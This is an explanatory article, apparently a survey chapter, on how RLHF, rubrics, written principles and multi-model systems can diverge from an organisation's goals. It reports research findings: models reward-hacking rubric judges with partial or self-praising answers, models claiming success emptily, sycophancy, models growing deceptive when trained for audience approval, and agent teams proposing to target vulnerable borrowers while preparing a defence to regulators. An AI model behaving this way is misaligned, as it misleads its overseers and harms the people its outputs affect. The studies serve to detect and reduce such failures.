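These results describe an earlier form of the method. Li and colleagues expected the same trends in larger models but did not test any, and the developers of leading models have since added many other kinds of training. Even in 2022, the effect on truthfulness depended on the data and the test, as InstructGPT made up less information than GPT-3. The experiment is most useful as a template for other experiments, because it measured each criterion separately at each stage.

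### An organisation's permissions and prohibitions

A company that deploys a model has its own rules. An insurer, for example, might allow its assistant to explain what a policy covers but forbid it to promise a payout or comment on a competitor's products. Requests for such promises or comments are generally harmless, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not teach it to refuse these. It also has to follow the company's instructions.

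The benchmark *COMPASS* (2026), by Choi, Lee and colleagues, tests whether models follow such rules. It covers eight industry settings, including healthcare and finance, each with a list of what the organisation allows and a list of what it prohibits. The researchers generated and checked 5,920 queries, some straightforward and others designed to get around the rules. The seven models tested handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly, but refused only 13% to 40% of disguised requests for something prohibited.

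An average over both kinds of query could hide this difference. If 90% of the insurer's customers ask permitted questions and 10% make disguised requests for a promise of payment, a model that correctly handles 95% of the permitted questions and 25% of the disguised requests scores 88% overall. Yet it gives the forbidden promise in response to three-quarters of the disguised requests. Real customers may seldom disguise their requests so skilfully, so the benchmark measures how well a model follows the rules when requests are skilfully disguised, not how often it breaks them in ordinary conversation.

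A single request can also involve several rules. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) observes that earlier benchmarks usually build each query from one policy, and introduces COPAL, a test in which one reply has to satisfy several. A customer might ask her insurer why it rejected her claim for a flooded cellar and what it paid her neighbour for the same flood. A good reply would explain the decision on her own claim and withhold the neighbour's details. A model would fail if it refused the whole request or answered all of it.

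Lists of rules don't cover the decisions that organisations make by judgment. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett ask whether a model reproduces how an organisation decides as well as what it decides. Two claims handlers might approve the same ninety claims out of a hundred, although one relies mainly on the cause of the damage and the other on how long the customer has held a policy. Their decisions would diverge once the mix of claims changed. Weller and Barkett found that models varied widely in how closely their decision process matched an organisation's, and that a model's price didn't predict how close the match was.

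None of this shows that preference training caused the failures. Almost every widely used chat model has had some preference training, so almost any fault will be found in a model trained this way, whatever caused it. Choi and colleagues compared finished products that differ in size, data and much else, as did Cheng and colleagues in their survey of 11 models. Only Li and colleagues varied the training itself under controlled conditions. OpenAI's rollback is the next-best evidence, but the update it reversed made several changes at once.

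Preference training is still a plausible cause. Raters who like helpful replies may teach a model to comply even when an organisation has prohibited what the user wants. But the models may instead fail to recognise a disguised request. Their training may also never have covered the situation, because general raters have not seen the insurer's list of prohibitions and cannot reward a model for keeping to it. The cause would then be missing supervision rather than excessive optimisation. A developer could investigate by putting the same queries to one model before and after its preference training, and then training it further on comparisons from raters who could see the organisation's rules. If the model then kept to the prohibitions, missing supervision would be the better explanation.

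### Training on the organisation's own costs

When general ratings leave out an organisation's goals, building those goals into the training may not be the best remedy. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) examines models that classify cases, such as X-rays with or without pneumonia, not models that write text. Engineers often train such a model with a heavier penalty for misses, because missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than raising a false alarm. In two applications, Autor and colleagues found that it worked better to train the model with a neutral penalty and then apply the organisation's trade-off to its predictions.

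They explain this by separating two things that training encourages: learning to tell cases apart, and choosing how to use what has been learned. The heavier penalty gives the right incentive for the choice but can weaken the incentive to learn.

Suppose the insurer wants to sort messages into urgent and routine ones, half of them are urgent, and missing an urgent message is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. With penalties of 9 and 1, a model that marks every message as urgent has an average penalty of 0.5, so learning to sort perfectly could lower its penalty by only 0.5. With neutral penalties of 5 and 5, the lowest average penalty without learning anything is 2.5, so learning to sort perfectly could lower it by five times as much. After neutral training, the insurer can treat any message as urgent if the model gives it more than a 10% chance of being urgent. At 10%, the expected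 harm of a miss, 0.1 × 9, equals the expected harm of a false alarm, 0.9 × 1.

The heavier penalty can sometimes help. If only one message in ten were urgent, the possible gain from learning would be 0.9 with the weighted penalties and only 0.5 with the neutral ones. An organisation would have to try both methods on its own data.

The finding also doesn't apply directly to a chat model, which produces a reply rather than a probability that someone can adjust later. But it does show that a training objective closer to an organisation's goal doesn't necessarily produce a model that serves that goal better. Anyone who replaces crowd ratings with the organisation's own priorities still needs to measure the resulting model against those priorities.

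### Crowd votes as a commercial target

Organisations often choose a model before taking their own measurements, and public rankings are an easy substitute. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes, became influential enough for developers to advertise their positions on it. In April 2025 Meta publicised a high position for its new model Llama 4 Maverick, but users had voted on an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one Meta released. The leaderboard's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected. When they added the released version, it ranked far lower.

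Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem was wider. It reported that some companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the results they liked. It identified 27 that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30%. In its experiments, training on such data greatly improved a model's results on a test with similar prompts.

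Testing many versions and publishing the highest-rated one is a form of best-of-N, with voters in place of the reward model. If a company enters 27 equally good versions and chance moves each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually remove this error, but not a real advantage gained by tuning the model to voters' tastes, which might include a liking for confident or flattering replies.

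The leaderboard's operators disputed the criticism, replying that they had announced their policy on pre-release testing, that every developer could use such testing, and that the site was partly meant to help developers find the version people prefer. This defence is reasonable if the goal is to please the people who vote. A company that wants to know whether an assistant will state its insurance policies correctly needs a different test, because the voters have never seen those policies. Meta's experimental version raises a more basic problem, since a customer who relied on its rank would have received a different model, which the voters had not judged.

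## Trials of alternatives to crowd ratings

Most substitutes for crowd ratings keep the rest of RLHF. The developer still tunes a model to score well on a reward, but bases that reward on written principles, a checklist or rules that the public proposed instead of raters' unexplained choices. Each substitute is still a proxy reward, so researchers have had to test it for over-optimisation too.

### Feedback from written principles

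In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human ratings of harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them.

First, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. The researchers show it a principle and ask it to criticise and rewrite its answer. They repeat this four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and then train a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.

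The next stage is RLHF with a model as the judge. The newly trained model generates two responses to each prompt. Another model compares them using a principle, such as an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and estimates the probability that each is better. These probabilities replace raters' votes on harm. The reward model learned from about 183,000 of them, along with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

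The principles express the researchers' goals, but training still reflects crowd workers' goals through the helpfulness comparisons, which made up over 40% of the data. It also depends on the judging model's unwritten interpretation of words like "ethical".

Crowd workers who compared the finished models found this one less harmful than a model trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harm, and it almost never evaded a question. However, the test favoured it, because the researchers told workers to prefer an explained objection to an evasion. Anthropic's earlier raters had judged only which response was more or less harmful, which probably taught the older model to evade sensitive subjects. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better definition of harmlessness, which human raters could have applied too.

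Too much training on the AI feedback made the model harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and a developer can do that without buying new ratings. But a principle can't supply missing facts, so the judging model would still need the insurance policy to pick the more accurate answer about the flooded cellar.

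### Published rules and whose instructions win

Developers now publish much longer documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 and a major update the next year. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes the update partly to outside feedback, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the opaque choices of crowd workers. That is true of the text, but outsiders can't see how much of it the model has learned in training.

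These documents also cover whose instructions take priority. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the organisation that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models generally gives the most weight to Anthropic, then the deploying organisation, then the user, though not as a strict ranking. It forbids the deploying organisation from turning Claude against users' basic interests.

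Under either document, an insurer can forbid its assistant from promising payouts, and a policyholder can't override the ban. Other policyholders give no instructions, so their interests count only if the developer's rules protect them. If the insurer told its assistant to discourage valid claims, the developer's rules would have to forbid the assistant from complying.

A clear order of priority doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, as the disguised requests in the COMPASS benchmark showed.

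### Scoring answers with a rubric

Rubrics turn general principles into a checklist for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of thousands of medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer as a guide. In the simplest version, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

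reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A rubric for the question about the flooded cellar, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Soothing answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that cover depends on the source of the water | 1.0 (essential) | No | Yes |
| Avoids assuring the customer that she is covered | 0.9 (pitfall) | No | Yes |
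| Asks where the water came from | 0.7 (important) | No | Yes |
| Shows sympathy | 0.3 (optional) | Yes | No |

The weights add up to 2.9, so the soothing answer scores 0.3/2.9, or 0.10, and the exact answer scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. At β = 5, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would favour the exact one by over 50 to 1. With the raters' reward, it favoured the soothing one by 144 to 1. The choice of criteria and weights has replaced the raters' goals with the insurer's.

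Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and kept 1,000 for testing. The judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which generally worked better than adding up fixed weights.

| What the judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
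| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubrics helped, and models could write them about as well as people if they had a reliable answer to work from. For the insurer, the policy could serve as that answer. A generic checklist, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

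GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes would also have done well in the test. On a multiple-choice science exam, where scores depended little on a judge's preferences, training with rubrics produced a smaller relative gain of up to 7% over training without them.

### Mistakes that a model judge rewards

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this kind of exploitation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' decisions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

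At regular intervals during training, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. In the cellar example, a judge might credit an answer for explaining a groundwater exclusion when the answer had mentioned only burst pipes.

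Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. They separately tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The other two showed no reward hacking, perhaps because the model rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance. A model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias.

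Features that tended to appear in good answers early in training became common sooner. Shapira and colleagues' formula implies this, since a trait spreads when it covaries with the reward. The experiment shows that a consistent bias can be enough to spoil training, but it doesn't show how large the biases of ordinary judges are. Self-praise also causes trouble without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a model judge can give high scores to answers that merely claim to be correct. At one stage of training, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41% of cases, so the rubric could no longer rank them.

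Developers can look for such problems by grading answers with a second, stronger judge during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats a growing gap between the two judges' scores as the sign of reward hacking, and argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide that growth. This is true if the bias adds the same amount to every score. But if both judges give higher scores to confident answers, both scores will rise as the model's answers become more confident, and the gap may not reveal the problem.

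### A correctly applied rubric with gaps

A better judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Suppose a third answer about the cellar repeats the exact answer, adds sympathy and invents a rule that customers lose their cover unless they report a flood within 24 hours. It meets all four criteria and scores 1.0. At β = 5, a model that was equally likely to give this answer or the exact one would now give the false one 63% of the time.

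Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine, even with the stronger training judge. When the three panel models had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original's answers on 78%. They also rated the trained model's answers without the rubric, scoring them about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The trained model's score on HealthBench, which also relies on rubrics, kept rising throughout training and did not reflect these lower ratings.

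Criteria about what an answer should contain carried 90% of the rubrics' weight, so adding material was an easy way to raise the score. Answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. A panel of models, rather than people, compared the final answers, and the models may share a bias against long answers that patients or doctors don't have.

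One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout*, leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same checklist twice. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins. In the cellar example, only a repair would help, because the rubric lacks a criterion about invented deadlines and leaving out other criteria can't add one.

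### Asking the public for the rules

A developer can also ask the public to propose and vote on the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this with 1,002 adults in the United States. Participants matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

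Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with, and participants added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers had removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained. An algorithm sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and each statement received a score:

consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

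Suppose two-thirds of participants belong to group 1, and a statement has the support of 90% of that group and 60% of the other. Its overall support is 80%, but its score is 0.54, well below the cutoff of about 0.72. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and is included. This scoring lets a sizeable minority block a statement, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring doesn't protect people too few or too scattered to form a group of their own, such as policyholders in one flood-prone valley.

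The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the judging model. They trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than Anthropic's version on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well at mathematics and general knowledge. Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and slightly favoured Anthropic's version for harmlessness. The public's version was more likely to explain why the moon landing was real, but it declined more often to give political opinions. These differences fit the principles, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether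 either model followed them.

Participants had real influence over the content, but the researchers decided which statements were feasible and set the cutoff for including statements so that the number of ideas matched Anthropic's constitution. For example, they excluded the proposal that an AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so. They also did not rank conflicting principles, which left those trade-offs to the model.

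OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, whose views on how models should behave largely agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's existing document on the subject. The company changed some of the document in response to the disagreements. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, it turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI kept the final say, and any change to the document still has to be trained into the model.

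Neither trial gave the public what Coyne calls authority, because participants had no way to make a developer carry out a decision it disliked. A sample of 1,000 can still provide good evidence of what people think, and OpenAI released its survey data, so others can check what it left out.

### Keeping disagreement visible

All these methods produce one set of rules or one reward for everyone. A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each group of raters, or a single one that takes information about the user as an input. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes a more modest change: the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. A wide range shows the developer that people disagree.

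Separate rewards make the choice of voting rule explicit. In the earlier example of policyholders with and without groundwater cover, the exact answer has a higher value both on average (0.94) and for the worse-off group (0.9). Giving each group its favourite answer raises the average to 1.

Tailoring works here because the insurer knows which policy each customer has. A general chatbot has to infer what its users want, often from their approval. Fitting a reward model to each user could therefore train the chatbot to take that user's side or, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible users.

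What the user likes may also harm other people. Suppose a policyholder wants help describing a groundwater flood as a burst pipe in a claim. She will rate that help highly, but other customers will pay for it through their premiums. A personalised reward contains no information about those customers, and a test that measures only whether users prefer their own version of the model would count the result as a success. Personalisation is much safer for tone or level of detail, which mainly affect the user. For anything that affects other people, it needs limits that the user can't change.

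### Are prohibitions easier to learn?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng (2026) argues that training should rely on prohibitions wherever it can. Which answer is better depends on the user, the setting and many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it. By contrast, Cheng claims, an error either occurs or it doesn't, and people can check for it without weighing everything else. Each new prohibition removes some bad answers without letting others back in, until nearly every remaining answer is acceptable.

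Cheng's paper contains no new experiments, and the results it cites support a narrower claim than the one it makes. In one, training that only penalised wrong solutions to mathematics problems worked as well as methods that also rewarded right ones. But mathematics has checkable answers, so this shows only that penalties work when somebody can reliably identify an error. Constitutional AI, the paper's other main example, used human comparisons for helpfulness, and its judge also compared responses, choosing the less harmful of two.

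Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, had a language model choose between pairs of responses according to 185 principles, then compared its choices with people's. Positively worded principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" response, matched people's preferences better than negatively worded ones, such as choosing the "least unreliable". Yet models trained on a constitution followed the negatively worded principles better. Prohibitions may therefore be easier for a model to follow but describe what people want less accurately. This is limited evidence about prohibitions, however, because "least unreliable" rewords a preference rather than prohibiting something.

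The rubric experiments contradict the claim that a list of prohibitions can be complete. Mahmoud and colleagues found it much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. In their experiment, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43% for positive criteria but fell from 52% to 50% for criteria about errors and unwanted content. The criteria about errors and unwanted content carried less than a tenth of the weight, so this was a weak test of whether models can learn them. A better test would give them more weight.

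Prohibitions can also conflict. The insurer might tell its assistant never to discourage a valid claim and never to suggest that a claim will be paid before an adjuster has seen the damage. A warning about groundwater may break the first rule, and reassurance may break the second. Saying nothing would obey both rules but make the assistant useless. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone still need positive guidance. The argument works best for narrow rules with clear violations, such as a ban on quoting a payout figure, which a program could enforce.

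### Decisions that move to the authors of the rules

Each substitute reduces some weakness of crowd ratings but gives somebody else a decision that raters used to make, often without knowing it.

| Substitute | What it improves | What its authors must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model feedback from written principles | States a goal that others can read and revise | What the principles say, and which model interprets them |
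| Rubrics | Makes the judge check specific points | Which facts and faults count, and how much |
| Public input | Draws on people outside the company and its rater pool | Whom to ask, and whether to accept the result |
| Separate or personalised rewards | Preserve differences between people | Who belongs to which group, and what protects outsiders |
| Prohibitions | Make clear violations easier to check | What to forbid, and which rule wins in a conflict |

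Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution also comes from combining people's preferences, in this case about principles, and that somebody must still use discretion when those principles conflict. The people who write the rules therefore face much the same disagreements as the raters, although they can give reasons for their choices.

Rubric writers also have more influence than any single rater. If one contractor overlooks the groundwater exclusion, others may notice it. If the insurer leaves customers' right to appeal out of its rubric, whether by oversight or to save money, the judge model will repeat the omission in every answer it scores. Publishing the rubric would let a regulator or a consumer group find the gap, but only the insurer or the developer could correct it.

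## Systems built from several models

A better rubric can improve the model that writes the insurer's replies, but it may not improve a system in which that model is one of several parts.

A system that connects components trained by different teams for different purposes is easy to confuse with two other arrangements. In one, a developer trains a single model on several objectives in turn. In the other, a company gives copies of one model different roles, such as manager, researcher and reviewer. Neither tests what happens when a company connects separately trained components, because the single model still does all the work itself and the copies have all had the same training.

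### One model, several objectives

Each signal used to train a chat model can cause a different fault. Imitating human text can teach the model human vices, comparisons can make it sycophantic, automatic tests can lead it to write code that passes without doing the job, and model judges can lead it to make empty claims of success. One model may pick up all of these faults and show different ones in different situations. Outsiders can then rarely tell which signal was responsible, as with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

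RLHF contains a mismatch of this kind even when human comparisons are the only source of feedback. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra divide the method into training the reward model, tuning the language model and evaluating the result. The reward model is measured by how well it predicts raters' choices, the language model by the reward it earns, and the final result by tests that may use exam questions or another model's ratings. Developers often assume that a good score on one measure leads to a good score on the next, but nothing in the method guarantees it.

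Each connection between the parts can fail. Reward models mispredict at least a quarter of raters' choices, and noise may not explain all of these errors. Developers spend extra computation looking for training runs in which the reward rises steadily, though a reward that is easy to raise may be a poor guide to quality. Lambert and Calandra think the connection between tuning and evaluation causes the least trouble, but that problems are easiest to see there, for example when a model's reward rises while its test scores fall. They recommend studying one connection at a time while holding everything else fixed.

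This is an argument rather than an experimental result, though experiments on over-optimisation support it. A company that deploys a single model can at least test the combined effect of all these objectives. With a system built from several models, it may test every component, find nothing wrong, and still get a bad result once it connects them.

### A chain of reasonable choices

Suppose the insurer wants to send policyholders a message after heavy rain. A writer model drafts three messages and forwards the two that its reward model predicts raters will like most. A filter then removes any message whose estimated risk of breaking the insurer's rules is above 0.5. Finally, a ranker sends the remaining message with the highest predicted number of clicks. None of the components measures a message's worth to policyholders, which the last column of the table gives out of ten.

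| Draft | Approval | Risk | Clicks | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general reassurance | 8 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| B: link for checking one's own cover | 6 | 0.2 | 9 | 7 |
| C: practical advice, with the refunds available for pumps | 9 | 0.6 | 7 | 8 |

The writer forwards C and A. The filter removes C, because a list of refunds looks like a promise of payment. The ranker can therefore send only A, and policyholders get a message worth 2. The writer alone would have sent C, worth 8, and the ranker alone would have sent B, worth 7.

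Every component did what it was trained to do. Training the writer to predict approval more accurately wouldn't help, since raters do like C and A best. A writer that forwarded two drafts at random would do better. Policyholders would receive B if it picked A and B or B and C, and A if it picked A and C, so the average worth would be 5.3.

This example uses numbers chosen to make the chain fail, and a small change reverses the conclusion. If C falsely promised payment to everyone with a wet cellar, the filter would prevent serious harm that the writer alone would cause. Whether a chain helps depends on which options each component removes before the next one selects from the rest.

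### Why a rating of the result does not rate the components

Suppose policyholders compare messages and say they prefer B to A. The insurer now knows something about the whole system, but not yet how to train the writer. With the filter's limit at 0.5, the writer should avoid forwarding A and C together. If the insurer raises the limit to 0.7, that pair becomes the best choice. C now passes the filter and attracts more clicks than A, so policyholders receive C, worth 8, while either of the other pairs still leads to B, worth 7. The insurer should now judge the writer's choice of A and C the opposite way, although neither the drafts nor the policyholders' wishes have changed.

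Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, found a similar problem in a real product. They asked GPT-4, which sends image requests to the image generator DALL-E, for three images of a cat getting progressively angrier. In one attempt, GPT-4 requested a calm cat, a slightly irritated one and a very angry one. In another, it requested a slightly annoyed cat, an angry one and a furious one. Both sets of descriptions showed increasing anger and DALL-E followed both, but only the second set produced images with a clear progression. Someone grading only the descriptions would have had no reason to prefer the second set.

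An obvious remedy is to train the components together on judgments of the final result. This is difficult because components often communicate in plain text. Training normally works out how a tiny change in each of a model's parameters would affect the result, and it can't follow such changes through a choice of words. The researchers' method, SysDPO, gets round this by using probabilities. If one model produces an intermediate text y from a request x, and another produces the final result z, then

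P(y, z | x) = P₁(y | x) · P₂(z | x, y)

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so each model contributes its own term, which the developer can adjust separately. SysDPO extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a model directly on comparisons. Relative to the system before training, SysDPO makes the whole sequence behind a preferred result more probable and the sequence behind a rejected result less probable. If the pictures of the calm, irritated and very angry cats lose a comparison, training makes both the descriptions behind them and DALL-E's kind of response to those descriptions less likely.

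A single comparison therefore penalises both models, even if only one caused the problem. The method relies on many varied examples to separate their contributions. Wang and colleagues prove that SysDPO makes a system's final outputs match the preferences in the data, but they assume unlimited comparisons that cover every combination of intermediate and final outputs. When a dataset records only final results, another version of the method generates a few likely intermediate texts and adds up their probabilities.

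### Tests of joint training

In one test, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote descriptions for Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Each request was for three pictures, each showing more of some quality, such as brightness, than the last. Before this training, the system produced the pictures in the right order in only 32% of cases, even though the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions.

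| Method | Sequences in the right order |
|---|---|
| No further training | 32% |
| Training only the image model | 38% |
| Training only the language model | 65% |
| No further training, but keeping the best of four sequences | 67% |
| Training both together | 73% |

Most of the improvement came from the model that wrote the descriptions, because the image model could not make up for poor ones. A program, rather than people, scored each picture for the quality in question, and the researchers used its scores both to create the training comparisons and to grade the final system. Some of the gain could therefore come from exploiting the program's mistakes.

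A second test measured the value of joint training more directly. One small language model drafted answers to questions and another improved them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the system's answers before and after training on 193 questions. It preferred the trained system's answers 57.3% of the time when the two models had been trained separately, and 66.4% when they had been trained together. Training only the model that improved the drafts, but on the quality of the system's final answer, gave 63.9%, which was still higher than training both models separately.

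The advantage was smaller when GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. The jointly trained system won 19.8% of the time and the separately trained one 16.6%, a difference of about six questions. The test suggests that feedback on the whole system is worth collecting, but it is too small to show how much that feedback helps. Separate training should also have worked comparatively well here because the two models had similar roles.

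### Local rewards that depend on the whole system

SysDPO adjusts the internal parameters of models, but a company may be able to change only a component's instructions, its settings or the choice of model. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that can adjust all of these. It gives each component its own reward model, called a local reward, and trains that model to favour outputs that lead to a better final result.

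To train the writer's local reward, the insurer would run two of the writer's shortlists through the filter and the ranker, then score the messages that come out. If any components behave randomly, it would repeat the run and average the scores. If messages were scored by worth, the shortlist of A and B would beat the shortlist of A and C by 7 to 2. The local reward learns from many such pairs, just as an ordinary reward model learns from raters' comparisons. The insurer can then use this reward to improve the writer without running the whole system for every change it considers.

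A local reward becomes outdated when another component changes, as in the example of the filter's limit. Optimas therefore gathers a small batch of new comparisons after each change and updates the rewards. It also accepts a change only if the whole system scores better on a separate set of examples.

Wu and colleagues tested how well a general model, GPT-4o, could do this job without such training. They gave it 20 examples to learn from and asked it to score pairs of intermediate outputs. Across five systems, it gave the higher score to the output that led to a better final result only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. The local rewards were right 78% of the time. Human raters might do better than GPT-4o, but they would face the same difficulty if they judged a component's output without seeing how the rest of the system used it.

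The full method improved all five systems. The table gives each system's score out of 100, on a measure suited to its task.

| System | Before | Best alternative method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Questions that need several searches | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing and checking code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

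Optimas's reported average gain of 11.9% over the best alternative is slightly too high. For product recommendation, Optimas is compared with the original system, although another method did better. For code, it is compared with a method that did worse than the original system. Comparing Optimas with the strongest other result on each task gives an average gain of 10.6%.

Several of the alternatives made a system worse, which suggests that optimising components can harm the whole in practice as well as in an invented example. DSPy, which improves the instructions given to language models, raised the score from 33.8 to 44.9 on questions that need several searches but lowered it from 21.2 to 18.2 on product recommendation. All three alternatives tried on the coding system lowered its score.

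### What joint training leaves unsolved

Changing one component at a time can miss improvements that require two changes at once. Suppose the writer forwards A and B, the filter's limit is 0.5, and policyholders receive B, worth 7. Raising the limit to 0.7 has no effect, because C is not on the shortlist. Forwarding A and C without raising the limit lowers the worth to 2. Policyholders receive C, worth 8, only if both changes are made. The convergence proof for Optimas does not rule this out, since it guarantees only that no change to a single component would improve the final system.

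A larger problem is that every component inherits the faults of the system's score, so joint training can align components with a goal only if the score measures that goal well. In the system for questions that need several searches, the score depended on how closely an answer's words overlapped with a reference answer. The local reward for the answer-writing component learned to rate short answers more highly, which suited the score but might not have suited a person who wanted an explanation. Similarly, if the insurer used clicks as its score, it would train the writer, the filter and the ranker to attract clicks.

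Scoring a system by its audience's response is particularly risky. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more successful and more deceptive. The experiment did not test systems whose components pass work to one another, but a company that used sales or votes to score such a system would put every component under the same pressure to win approval.

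### Teams made from copies of one model

A team can also fail when its members have the same training and the same goal. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group, whether people or AI systems, hold incompatible goals. If six members of a claims team want to pay quickly, four want to investigate first, and these goals conflict completely, the score is 2 × 6 × 4 / (10 × 9), or 0.53. A team of copies that all pursued the same goal would score zero. But the measure does not account for how members divide their work, which can matter as much as whether they agree.

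In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, tested the effect of dividing work among several agents. An agent here is a language model with a role and a set of tools. The researchers gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams, and within each comparison they used the same model for the single agent and every team member.

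In ten of the tasks, agents wrote business proposals. The researchers based these tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. In the teams, agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one agent wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the roles and simulated a discussion between them before writing. In the other two tasks, agents wrote software to recommend news or to decide which hospital patients to treat.

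In one request, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. It noted that its most profitable customers included poorer households and some minority communities, who often extended their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target vulnerable people and proposed fairer products and financial education. A team of agents proposed finding areas with household incomes below $45,000 and encouraging customers there to refinance. The team also recommended keeping records to help the bank defend itself to regulators.

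Seven models graded the proposals for business value and for how well they followed principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution. On scales from 1 to 7, the single agent's proposal scored 2 for business value and 7 for following the principles, while the team's scored 5.5 and 2.5. The second score measures how well a proposal follows a published specification, and Shen and colleagues do not claim that it determines what is ethical.

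With Anthropic's Opus 4.1, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher than teams for adherence across the ten business tasks. This was partly because single agents refused more often, and a refusal usually earns a very high score for adherence. When the researchers excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Teams did better on business goals.

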